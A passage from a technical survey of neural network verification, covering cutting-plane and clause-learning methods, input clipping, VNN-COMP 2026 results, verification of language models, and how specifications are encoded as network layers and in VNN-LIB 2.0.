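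Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends beta-CROWN's multipliers to arbitrary cuts. A cut can involve indicators and neurons from any layers. They get the cuts from a commercial mixed-integer solver with its splitting turned off. The solver runs on the CPU and sends new cuts to the GPU, which continues branch and bound in the meantime.

They tested it on 100 queries for each of three CIFAR-10 networks:

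| Network | Average cases, beta-CROWN | Average cases, with cuts | Average time, beta-CROWN | Average time, with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 208,018 | 2,581 | 118 s | 4.1 s |
| Wide | 116,913 | 2,095 | 78 s | 3.0 s |
| Deep | 41 | 111 | 5.7 s | 3.9 s |

A few difficult queries account for most of the time saved. On the Base network, beta-CROWN timed out on three queries, each counted as 3,600 seconds, and these contribute 108 seconds of its 118-second average. With cuts, the verifier solved every query. On the Deep network, the average number of cases went up with cuts, but it was small with or without them.

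On much larger networks, the mixed-integer solver may not find any cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid the solver with a method called BICCOS, which turns each proved leaf into a cut. If the splits leading to the leaf made the ReLUs in a set P active and those in a set M inactive, the cut is

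(sum of z_i over P) − (sum of z_i over M) ≤ (number of ReLUs in P) − 1.

In Query B, once the verifier has proved the leaf where x3 and x4 are both active, it can add the cut z3 + z4 ≤ 1. Together with x5 ≤ 2·z3 and x6 ≤ 2·z4, this cut gives x7 ≤ 2, which proves the property for the rest of the input square without further splits. Unlike an ordinary cut, it removes some real inputs, such as x1 = 1, x2 = 0, but they all belong to the leaf already proved.

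However, such a cut rarely helps in the tree that produced it. In the tree for Query B, every other leaf already has x3 or x4 inactive, so z3 + z4 ≤ 1 adds nothing. Zhou, Brix and colleagues therefore start several small trees with different splits and share the cuts among them. They also try to shorten each cut by dropping the splits that seem to matter least and checking whether the bound still proves the leaf. A shorter cut rules out more combinations, so the verifier also explores shallow cases first, because their cuts are already short.

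BICCOS was tested on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. It raised the number of properties proved from 119 to 125 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark, where at most 168 could be true, and from 135 to 140 on a TinyImageNet benchmark, where at most 157 could be true. Cuts from the mixed-integer solver had brought no improvement on either benchmark.

### Clipping the input region

A bound that fails to prove a property for a whole region may still prove it for part of that region. DeepPoly's bound for Query B was x7 ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 2.5 when x1 is at most 0.5, so only inputs with x1 above 0.5 still need checking. On that smaller box, DeepPoly gives x7 ≤ 2.4 and proves the property without any splits.

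Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use this idea throughout the search. Each failed bound, and each ReLU split, gives a linear constraint that any remaining counterexample must satisfy. They use these constraints in two ways:

- *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box as far as each constraint allows, using a simple formula, and then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons over the smaller box.
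- *Complete clipping* applies the constraints directly to the bounds of selected hidden neurons, using a multiplier for each constraint as in beta-CROWN.

Verifiers had usually kept the hidden neurons' ranges fixed during the search because recomputing them took too long. In one example from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, a full recomputation takes about 10 seconds per case, while re-evaluating the stored bounds takes 0.3 seconds. Complete clipping is also fast. With one constraint, the bound is a piecewise linear function of the multiplier, so the best value is at one of its corners, which the verifier can find by sorting. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. This was about 880 times faster than the Gurobi solver, even with Gurobi limited to ten iterations.

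They tested three benchmarks that suit input splitting. One, lsnc, concerns the stability of neural network controllers, and another, nn4sys, covers networks for computer systems. The table gives the total number of cases, in millions.

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 | 92.4 | 5.3 | 99 s | 84 s |
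| ACAS Xu | 7.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, 79% and 52%, but on ACAS Xu and nn4sys it took longer than relaxed clipping because each case took longer to process. Across these benchmarks, clipping let the tool prove only one more property, which was on ACAS Xu.

Clipping mattered more on harder control problems. For one quadrotor controller, the tool without clipping failed to finish within three days. Relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours and complete clipping in about 22, after more than a billion cases. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished.

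### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT organises the search like a modern SMT solver. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, based it on DPLL(T), the algorithm that such solvers widely use. The DPLL part chooses ReLU states, and the theory part (T) checks them against the arithmetic of the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes the main loop:

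1. Choose a state for an undecided ReLU.
2. Use the saved clauses to work out any other states that this choice forces.
3. Use linear programming and a set abstraction to check whether a counterexample could exist with these states.
4. If none could, find the choices responsible, save a clause that forbids the combination, and undo choices until the clause no longer fails.
5. Continue until every ReLU has a possible state, which means SAT, or until no options remain, which means UNSAT.

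In Query B, x3 and x4 cannot both be active in a counterexample, so NeuralSAT would save the clause "x3 is inactive or x4 is inactive". If NeuralSAT later makes x3 active, the clause forces x4 to be inactive before it computes any bounds. NeuralSAT can also restart the search with different choices and keep the clauses it has saved.

Reluplex's conflict analysis starts from the same kind of contradiction but uses it to decide how many splits to undo. NeuralSAT also saves the splits that caused the contradiction as a clause, so it can avoid the same combination of splits elsewhere in the search.

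This clause and the BICCOS cut z3 + z4 ≤ 1 forbid the same combination, but the clause has no effect until the solver has chosen a state for x3 or x4, while the cut tightens the linear relaxation immediately. That is why the cut could prove Query B from the top of a new tree. Zhou, Brix and colleagues see this immediate tightening as the main advantage of cuts over learned clauses, and note that a verifier could convert learned clauses into cuts.

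### Learning lemmas before a conflict

NeuralSAT and BICCOS learn only from cases they have already worked through. Davis and Wu instead look for useful facts before the search starts. Their method sets each unstable ReLU to active and then to inactive, and runs a quick bounding pass each time. If a state is found to be impossible, the ReLU must have the other state throughout the search. If a state forces another ReLU to be active or inactive, the method saves that implication.

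In the example network, making the ReLU for x3 inactive sets x5 to 0. Then x8 = −x6, which cannot be positive, so the ReLU for x8 must also be inactive. If the ReLU for x4 is inactive instead, x8 equals x5, which cannot be negative, so the ReLU for x8 must be active.

A SAT solver combines these implications to rule out cases without computing bounds. The implications can also shorten cuts. If a cut forbids a combination that includes "x3 inactive" and "x8 inactive", the method can drop the second condition because it follows from the first. The method repeats the quick tests when the search has fixed more ReLUs for the whole query, since the tighter bounds may reveal new implications.

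Davis and Wu added this method to Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN, which already learned from conflicts. The Marabou tests had a limit of 20 minutes per query.

| Verifier and benchmark | Proved before | Proved with lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 | 137 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 242 | 266 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 |
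| Alpha-beta-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 |

The gains were much larger for Marabou, but on SafeNLP it found 21 fewer counterexamples, probably because the lemmas changed the order in which it explored the cases. The quick tests took 19% of Marabou's running time on MNIST and less than 3% on the other two benchmarks.

The lemmas describe the network over an input region, so some could also be useful for later queries. Davis and Wu suggest saving them between related queries, as Elsaleh and colleagues do with learned conflicts.

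## What can verifiers prove in 2026?

The broadest evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on a shared set of queries. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN won and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Each answer applies only to a particular network, property and range of inputs, which vary widely between queries.

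### Rules and standings

In the competition, an *instance* is a query made up of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a *benchmark* is a set of related instances. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants. Ladner and colleagues also report an extended track of six benchmarks with 245 instances.

Teams chose between cloud machines of equal cost. Ten tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The other three used 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

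A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, whether it was a proof or a counterexample. It got nothing for "unknown" and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Speed did not matter as long as the tool finished in time. The organisers then rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, and added up the results.

| Place | Tool | Place in 2025 | Score | Proved | Violated | Total solved |
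|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 4 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | – | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
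| 8 | n2v | – | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | – | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | 6 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 7 | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | – | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports the 2025 placings. That year's competition had 16 regular benchmarks and seven tools in the final evaluation. Alpha-beta-CROWN has won every year since 2021. The top three tools of 2026 finished in the same order in the extended track.

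Every benchmark has the same weight, so the scores do not measure how large a network a tool can handle. A tool that settled all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters got 100 points, and it got the same for settling 1,080 queries about text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. A score of 100 also means only that no other tool did better. On one benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN earned it by solving 38 of 60 instances. Counting solved instances is no better, because the small text classifiers supply almost a third of all instances.

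### A simple baseline

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered as a baseline. It runs a gradient-based attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN. If none of these settles the query, it returns "unknown", because it never splits a query into cases.

It found 85% as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The difference varied greatly between benchmarks:

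| Benchmark | Instances | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 180 | 21 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| Networks for computer systems | 194 | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 139 |

The zeros for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are partly due to the benchmarks' designers leaving out the images that CROWN can easily prove robust. They did the same for a benchmark of vision transformers. Without these three benchmarks, alpha-beta-CROWN still leads by 1,593 proofs to 544.

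Case splitting does not explain all of the remaining gap. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has no results on eight benchmarks. Seven other tools each solved all 62 instances of one of those benchmarks, so the cause there was probably a technical problem or a lack of speed. Supporting many kinds of network and running quickly on them is a large part of what the leading tools offer.

### Vibecheck

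The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call Vibecheck "vibe-coded", meaning the AI wrote the code from their instructions.

Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and optimised ReLU slopes with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on the GPU. Most of these techniques were already in the literature, and its two developers say only that the solver is "maybe new". Both are experienced in the field. They also work on nnenum, an older verifier, and one of them, Bak, helps organise the competition.

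Vibecheck came very close to the state of the art, with the best score, or a tie for it, on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It fell furthest behind alpha-beta-CROWN on traffic-sign classifiers, where it found 22 counterexamples and alpha-beta-CROWN found 36. Many of the benchmarks come from earlier years, so developers can tune their tools to them in advance. Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing tuning in future competitions.

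### The aircraft networks, nine years on

The competition still uses the ACAS Xu networks and the ten properties from the Reluplex study. It checks the first four properties on all 45 networks, which brings the total to 186 instances. Each has a time limit of 116 seconds.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved every instance, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. Each found 139 proofs and 47 violations. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of property 1. PyRAT proved it in under three seconds on every network, not counting start-up time. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since PyRAT had a GPU.

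### What makes a query hard

Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. The table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks, from the largest network to the smallest.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What must hold | Proved | Violated | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Same label when selected pixels change, from one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
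| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label when each pixel changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice given to pilots | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Same class for a range of sentence encodings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Controller stability | 275 | A controlled quadrotor model stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |

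Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all of the properties for VGG-16, even though this image classifier has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two transformers. The changes to the images were probably small enough to leave most of the network's ReLUs stable, which would have left the verifier little to approximate.

The controller networks are by far the smallest in the table, but only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about them. The properties to be proved cover regions of the system's states much larger than the neighbourhood of a single image.

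Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, tests the effect of unstable neurons directly. It rewrites the network in an existing query to compute exactly the same function with more unstable ReLUs. This makes the property harder to verify without changing whether it is true. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, while Bright solved 82 and SuperSimple 52.

Transformers are difficult for a different reason. Their attention layers multiply neuron values by each other, and these products stay nonlinear when a verifier fixes the states of some ReLUs. Bounds on them can also be loose. Suppose the example network had a neuron computing x3·x4. Since x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2, the product equals x1² − x2² and never exceeds 1. But a verifier that uses only the ranges of x3 and x4, each from −2 to 2, gets an upper bound of 4, even with the tightest convex relaxation over those ranges.

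The transformers in the competition were simplified, with two or three layers, three attention heads, and batch normalisation in place of the usual layer normalisation, which is harder to bound. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false claims of proof.

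### Networks trained for verification

Certified training makes bounds tighter, but networks trained this way can still take a long time to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images for which the verifier proved that the network gives the correct label throughout the allowed region. The last column adds the share of images that timed out to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest possible robust accuracy.

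| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
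| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. These timeouts leave it unclear which of the networks in the first two rows is more robust. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could still be more robust by several percentage points. The competition benchmark, on which alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 of 60 queries, used ten queries for each network and deliberately included some that had timed out.

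Training can also make a proof possible where robustness to noise matters directly. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* bounds the error of a network that reconstructs images from a noisy radio signal. Training the network to be less sensitive to its input lowered the upper bound on the mean error from above 1 to 0.08. In a test with real radio equipment and images from ten classes, the worst error was 0.082, within the proved limit of 0.128 for that test.

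### Using several GPUs

A verifier must store the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds in memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing this data between two GPUs, both adapted from methods for training large models.

*Tensor parallelism* divides both the weights and the coefficients. It reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes in a test that computed robustness bounds for changes of up to 0.01 per input. The network had a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and more than a billion weights. On deeper networks, the method falls back on interval arithmetic for some of the hidden layers, which keeps the bounds sound but makes them much looser. For a network with six layers of 256 neurons, they differed from the single-GPU bounds by up to 792.

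*Fully sharded data parallelism* divides only the weights. Each GPU stores half of every layer and assembles the full layer just before using it. The bounds are identical to those from a single GPU, and the method reduced peak memory on wide fully connected networks by 34% to 39%. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a branch-and-bound proof of local robustness for a CIFAR-100 network from the competition. That network has only a few million parameters, so the billion-weight test should not be read as a complete proof at that scale.

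### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. Verifiers that use the model's weights can avoid this, but they need a set of inputs with a simple description.

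One such set is a small region around a prompt's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses these regions to check whether the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2 keeps the same next-token prediction. With a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are weaker than proofs from a sound verifier because the method relies on a safety multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 certified 54% but produced some false certificates. A multiplier of 2 produced none in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but false certificates could still occur elsewhere. Replacing one word with another would also probably change the embeddings by much more than 0.002.

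Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow for actual changes of wording. For each word, they include the embeddings of its synonyms and every point between them. They verify *sparse autoencoders* and similar networks, which researchers use to translate a model's internal values into features that people can understand. The verifier bounds how far such a network's output can be from the values it should reproduce. On GPT-2, this gap was larger in the later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proved bound by about 90%.

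Existing verifiers cannot propagate the set of synonyms through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff check each layer separately, using a region built from the values that reach that layer. The proof shows how closely the autoencoder follows the model, but not whether the model behaves well. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences in which one word was replaced by a synonym.

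The developers of NeuralSAT are also working towards a set abstraction for large GPT models, which they call ZonoGPT.

The safeNLP benchmark avoids the problem of size by verifying only a small classifier. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the sentences into two classes. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and drew the smallest box containing their encodings. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box in 418 cases and found a counterexample in 662. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, since a box also contains points that no paraphrase produces. A proof covers only the encodings inside the box. It does not guarantee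 that the encoding of a new paraphrase will fall inside the box, or that a chatbot using the classifier will reply honestly or safely.

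## Why are specifications often built into the network?

DeepPoly puts x11 between 1 and 5.5 and x12 between 0 and 2, which does not settle Query A. Going by those ranges alone, x11 could be 1 at an input where x12 is 2. The remedy is to add an output for the difference that settled the query by hand:

x13 = x11 − x12 = x9 + 1.

Query A now asks whether x13 is always positive, which is true because x9 is never negative.

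The proof works because x10, which is part of both outputs, cancels, but it must cancel before the verifier replaces neurons with numbers. Back-substitution simplifies the formula before it inserts any ranges, so x10 cancels automatically. Interval arithmetic goes layer by layer, so if x13 is a separate layer after x11 and x12, its lower limit is 1 − 2 = −1, as before. But two affine layers in a row can be multiplied into one, which computes x13 directly as x9 + 1. Interval arithmetic then puts x13 between 1 and 5, which proves the property.

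| Method | Lower bound from separate ranges | With x13 as an extra layer | With x13 merged into the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepPoly | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The way a specification reaches the verifier therefore affects the precision of the bounds. It is not only a matter of notation.

### Turning a property into layers

The same idea works for more complicated properties. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) gives a standard construction, which produces a network with one output that is at least 0 exactly when the property holds:

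- A linear condition c·y ≥ b on the outputs y becomes a final affine layer that computes c·y − b.
- "And" becomes the smaller of two such values, min(a, b).
- "Or" becomes the larger, max(a, b).

A ReLU network can compute both exactly, since

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Suppose a classifier must score class 0 above classes 1 and 2 by at least m. The added layers compute min(y0 − y1 − m, y0 − y2 − m), as Zhou and colleagues describe in their work on clipping. The affine part is a *specification matrix* with one row per rival class.

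The construction covers every combination of "and" and "or" over linear conditions. Boetius and Leue (2023) note in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that any such formula can be written as "and" groups joined by "or", so the final output is a maximum of minimums.

### One combined query or several

A digit classifier has nine margins, which are the differences between its label's score and the scores of the other nine digits. A verifier can check each margin separately or check a single output, the minimum of all nine. Separate checks usually give better bounds because they add only affine layers to the network, while computing the minimum adds ReLUs that the verifier has to relax.

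The example network shows the loss. Suppose the property is that x5 and x6 are each at most 2. DeepPoly's ranges prove both parts immediately. The combined version asks whether min(2 − x5, 2 − x6) is ever negative:

1. min(2 − x5, 2 − x6) = 2 − x5 − ReLU(x6 − x5)
2. x6 − x5 lies between −2 and 2, so the chord gives ReLU(x6 − x5) ≤ 0.5·(x6 − x5) + 1
3. The minimum is therefore at least 1 − 0.5·(x5 + x6) = 1 − 0.5·x7
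4. Since DeepPoly's upper limit for x7 is 3, the bound is −0.5.

The true minimum is 0, so the combined query fails on a property that was easy to prove in two parts. A complete verifier would still prove the property by splitting.

Separate queries also have a drawback, because a verifier that has to split may repeat many of the same splits for each of the nine rivals. It can still compute the ranges of the hidden neurons just once, since these are the same for every rival.

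"Or" is different because neither part has to hold everywhere. Consider the trivial property that x3 is at least 0 or at most 0. Both parts are false on their own, so checking them separately is useless. The combined output is

max(−x3, x3) = −x3 + ReLU(2·x3).

DeepPoly bounds this ReLU from below by either 0 or 2·x3, which leaves −x3 or x3, and both can be −2. Alpha-CROWN can use the line with slope 0.5, which is x3 itself. The two terms then cancel and the bound is exactly 0.

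An object-detection benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' competition has a property of this kind. The network outputs five bounding boxes for each of 169 grid cells, and the property holds if at least one box still identifies the object.

### Property reduction in DNNV

Early verifiers often accepted only one kind of property. MIPVerify accepted only local robustness properties, and researchers wrote a custom version of Reluplex for each of the ten aircraft properties. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) introduced a tool that simplifies the network, changes the property into a form the verifier supports, and translates both into the verifier's input format.

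Its method for changing the property, *property reduction*, works as follows:

1. Negate the property, so that it describes a counterexample.
2. Rewrite the result as groups of linear inequalities, where a counterexample must satisfy every inequality in at least one group.
3. For each group, add a layer with one ReLU per inequality. For an inequality a·y ≤ b, the ReLU computes max(0, a·y − b), which is 0 if the inequality holds and otherwise measures how far it is from holding.
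4. Add a final layer with two outputs, the sum of these ReLUs and the constant 0.
5. Ask the verifier to prove that the first output is always greater than the second.

If the two outputs are equal for some input, every inequality in the group holds and that input is a counterexample. The new network therefore looks like a classifier with two classes, "not a violation" and "violation", and a verifier that handles only robustness can check it. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all the new properties hold.

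In one example, a network sorts pictures of clothing. Whenever it labels a picture "coat", the score for "pullover" must be at least the score for "sneaker". A counterexample is an input for which "coat" scores highest and "pullover" scores below "sneaker". These conditions form one group, so there is one new query. For Query A, the only inequality is x11 − x12 ≤ 0, and the added ReLU computes max(0, x9 + 1), which is never below 1.

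Shriver and colleagues counted how many pairings of 13 verifiers with 19 benchmarks would run. They excluded pairs where the verifier could not handle the network's activation functions, which left 223. Of these, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) worked with it. Planet, an early exact verifier, went from 5 benchmarks to 16, and nnenum from 1 to 13. These figures measure whether a verifier can run on a benchmark, not how many queries it solves. They also combine the effects of property reduction, network simplification and format translation.

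The same team's DNNF uses the reduction to look for counterexamples. Many attack programs are also designed for robustness problems, and the reduction lets them attack other properties. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), these properties include direct comparisons between a network's output and its input.

### Agate

DNNV and DNNF create one network for each group of inequalities. Agate, which Shriver entered in the 2026 competition, combines all the groups into a single model that encodes the whole question of whether a counterexample exists.

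The rest of the verifier can then be very simple. Agate runs an attack and a bounding method in parallel, mostly on the GPU. The bounding method is interval arithmetic with splits of the input region. Neither needs code for particular kinds of property, because the model already contains the property.

Combining the groups need not make an interval method much less precise. If it bounds minimums directly, the lower limit of min(a, b) is the smaller of the two lower limits, as it would be with separate queries. The extra loss in the example above came from relaxing a ReLU inside the minimum. Agate's competition result is poor evidence about the design, since a bug made many of its counterexamples invalid.

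### Composite networks in the competition

Several competition benchmarks add much more than a few output layers.

| Benchmark | Original network | What the designers built in |
|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | Controller that steers a taxiing aircraft | A connection that carries the inputs to the output |
| ml4acopf | Predictor of settings for a power grid | Physical constraints on the grid |
| cersyve | Safety certificate for a control system | The system's dynamics, its controller and its safety constraints |
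| LSNC | Controller for a quadrotor | The quadrotor's dynamics and a stability certificate |
| dist-shift | Digit classifier | A generative model that distorts the images |
| cGAN | Generator of road images | A second network that estimates the distance to the vehicle in the image |

The LinearizeNN property limits how far the controller's output y can be from a linear approximation A·x + b, so the limits on y depend on the input x. Its designers say the specification format could not express such limits, so they added a *skip connection*, which copies x past the other layers to the output, and a linear layer for each approximation.

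The skip connection also improves precision. One property of the example network is that x7 never exceeds x1 by more than 2. The separate ranges of x7 and x1 only bound the difference by 3 − (−1) = 4. If the network outputs x7 − x1, back-substitution gives x7 − x1 ≤ (x1 + 2) − x1 = 2, which proves the property.

In ml4acopf, the first part of the model predicts how a grid should operate, using only affine layers and ReLUs. The second part measures how badly the prediction breaks rules such as power balance at each node and limits on the flow through each line. This measurement needs squares, sines and cosines. The designers put it in the network because the specification format had no trigonometric functions.

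The two control benchmarks concern what happens after the controller acts. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each state a number, like an energy, and if V always falls as the system moves, the system settles down. Checking this requires V at the next state, which depends on the controller and the physics, so LSNC includes both in one small network. Cersyve does the same for a certificate meant to keep a system within its safety limits, and its two output conditions must hold over the whole state space.

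In dist-shift, the added part comes before the classifier. The property concerns images of sheared digits, which do not form a simple region of pixel values. Singh and colleagues handled rotations by enclosing the images in many boxes. Dist-shift instead uses a generative model trained to produce the distorted images from a short code, so a simple region of codes represents a complicated set of images. In cGAN, the output condition is difficult to express because no formula gives the distance to a car in a picture, so a second network estimates it.

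### Properties of two inputs

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. For example, the nn4sys benchmark includes networks that estimate the size of a database query's result, and some of its specifications require *monotonicity*, meaning a larger input must produce a larger output.

Boetius and Leue build such properties from ordinary network parts. The first layers take any two values for the chosen input and output their minimum and maximum, so the pair is always in the right order. One copy of the network receives the smaller value and another receives the larger. A final layer subtracts one result from the other. They prove that this composite network satisfies its one-output property exactly when the original network satisfies the specification.

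They use the same method to limit how fast an output can change and to check fairness with one copy of the network for each value of a sensitive attribute such as gender. Their paper contains no experiments.

Two copies are harder to bound than one. In the example network, x7 never falls when x1 rises and x2 stays the same. Let x1′ be the larger value of the first input and x7′ the resulting value of x7:

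- Separate ranges give x7′ − x7 ≥ 0 − 3 = −3.
- With lower lines of slope 0.5, x7′ is at least x1′. Since x7 is at most x1 + 2, the difference is at least x1′ − x1 − 2, which is never below −2.

The true minimum is 0. Sharing the inputs helps a little, but the verifier still relaxes each copy of a ReLU separately. One copy's output can be at the top of its triangle while the other's is at the bottom, although the real ReLUs would give almost the same output for nearby inputs.

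### Precision, interfaces and language

There are three reasons for changing the network in these examples. The first is precision, which is the main benefit of merging x13 into the last layer. Even with a perfect specification format, a verifier would need to form that difference somewhere, or it would lose the cancellation.

A second reason is that many verifiers' interfaces accept only a few types of property, which is why DNNV adds layers to the network. A developer can remove this need by supporting more types, but that means writing the same kind of translation inside the verifier.

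The third reason is the specification language. VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's standard format until 2026, assumed one network with one input and one output. Its variables began with X for input elements and Y for output elements, and a user could not refer to a second network or a hidden neuron. A better format removes this obstacle but does not tighten the bounds.

Version 1.0 also had no precise definition, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that tools implemented incompatible variants. Descriptions of what it allowed also differ. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues say both versions provide the same arithmetic operations.

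### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. A query now starts by declaring its networks and naming their inputs and outputs. It can also name hidden values, which is useful for Query B. The earlier sections had to treat x7 as an output by cutting the network off there. In version 2.0, after a line that gives the version number, the query could be:

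```
(declare-network example
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-hidden H float32 [2] "second_affine")
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> H[0] 2.5))
```

H holds x7 and x8, and "second_affine" is the name of that layer's output in the network file. The last line describes a counterexample, since users still have to negate the property themselves. For Query A, that line would be `(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))`.

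A query can also declare several networks. `equal-to` declares that two of them are the same network, as in a monotonicity check. `isomorphic-to` declares that they have the same structure but different weights, as with a network before and after retraining.

Previously, users had to merge such networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object because the merged file is not the one that will run in practice, and because it does not show that two of its parts are copies. With the new declarations, a solver can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically, but give no measurements.

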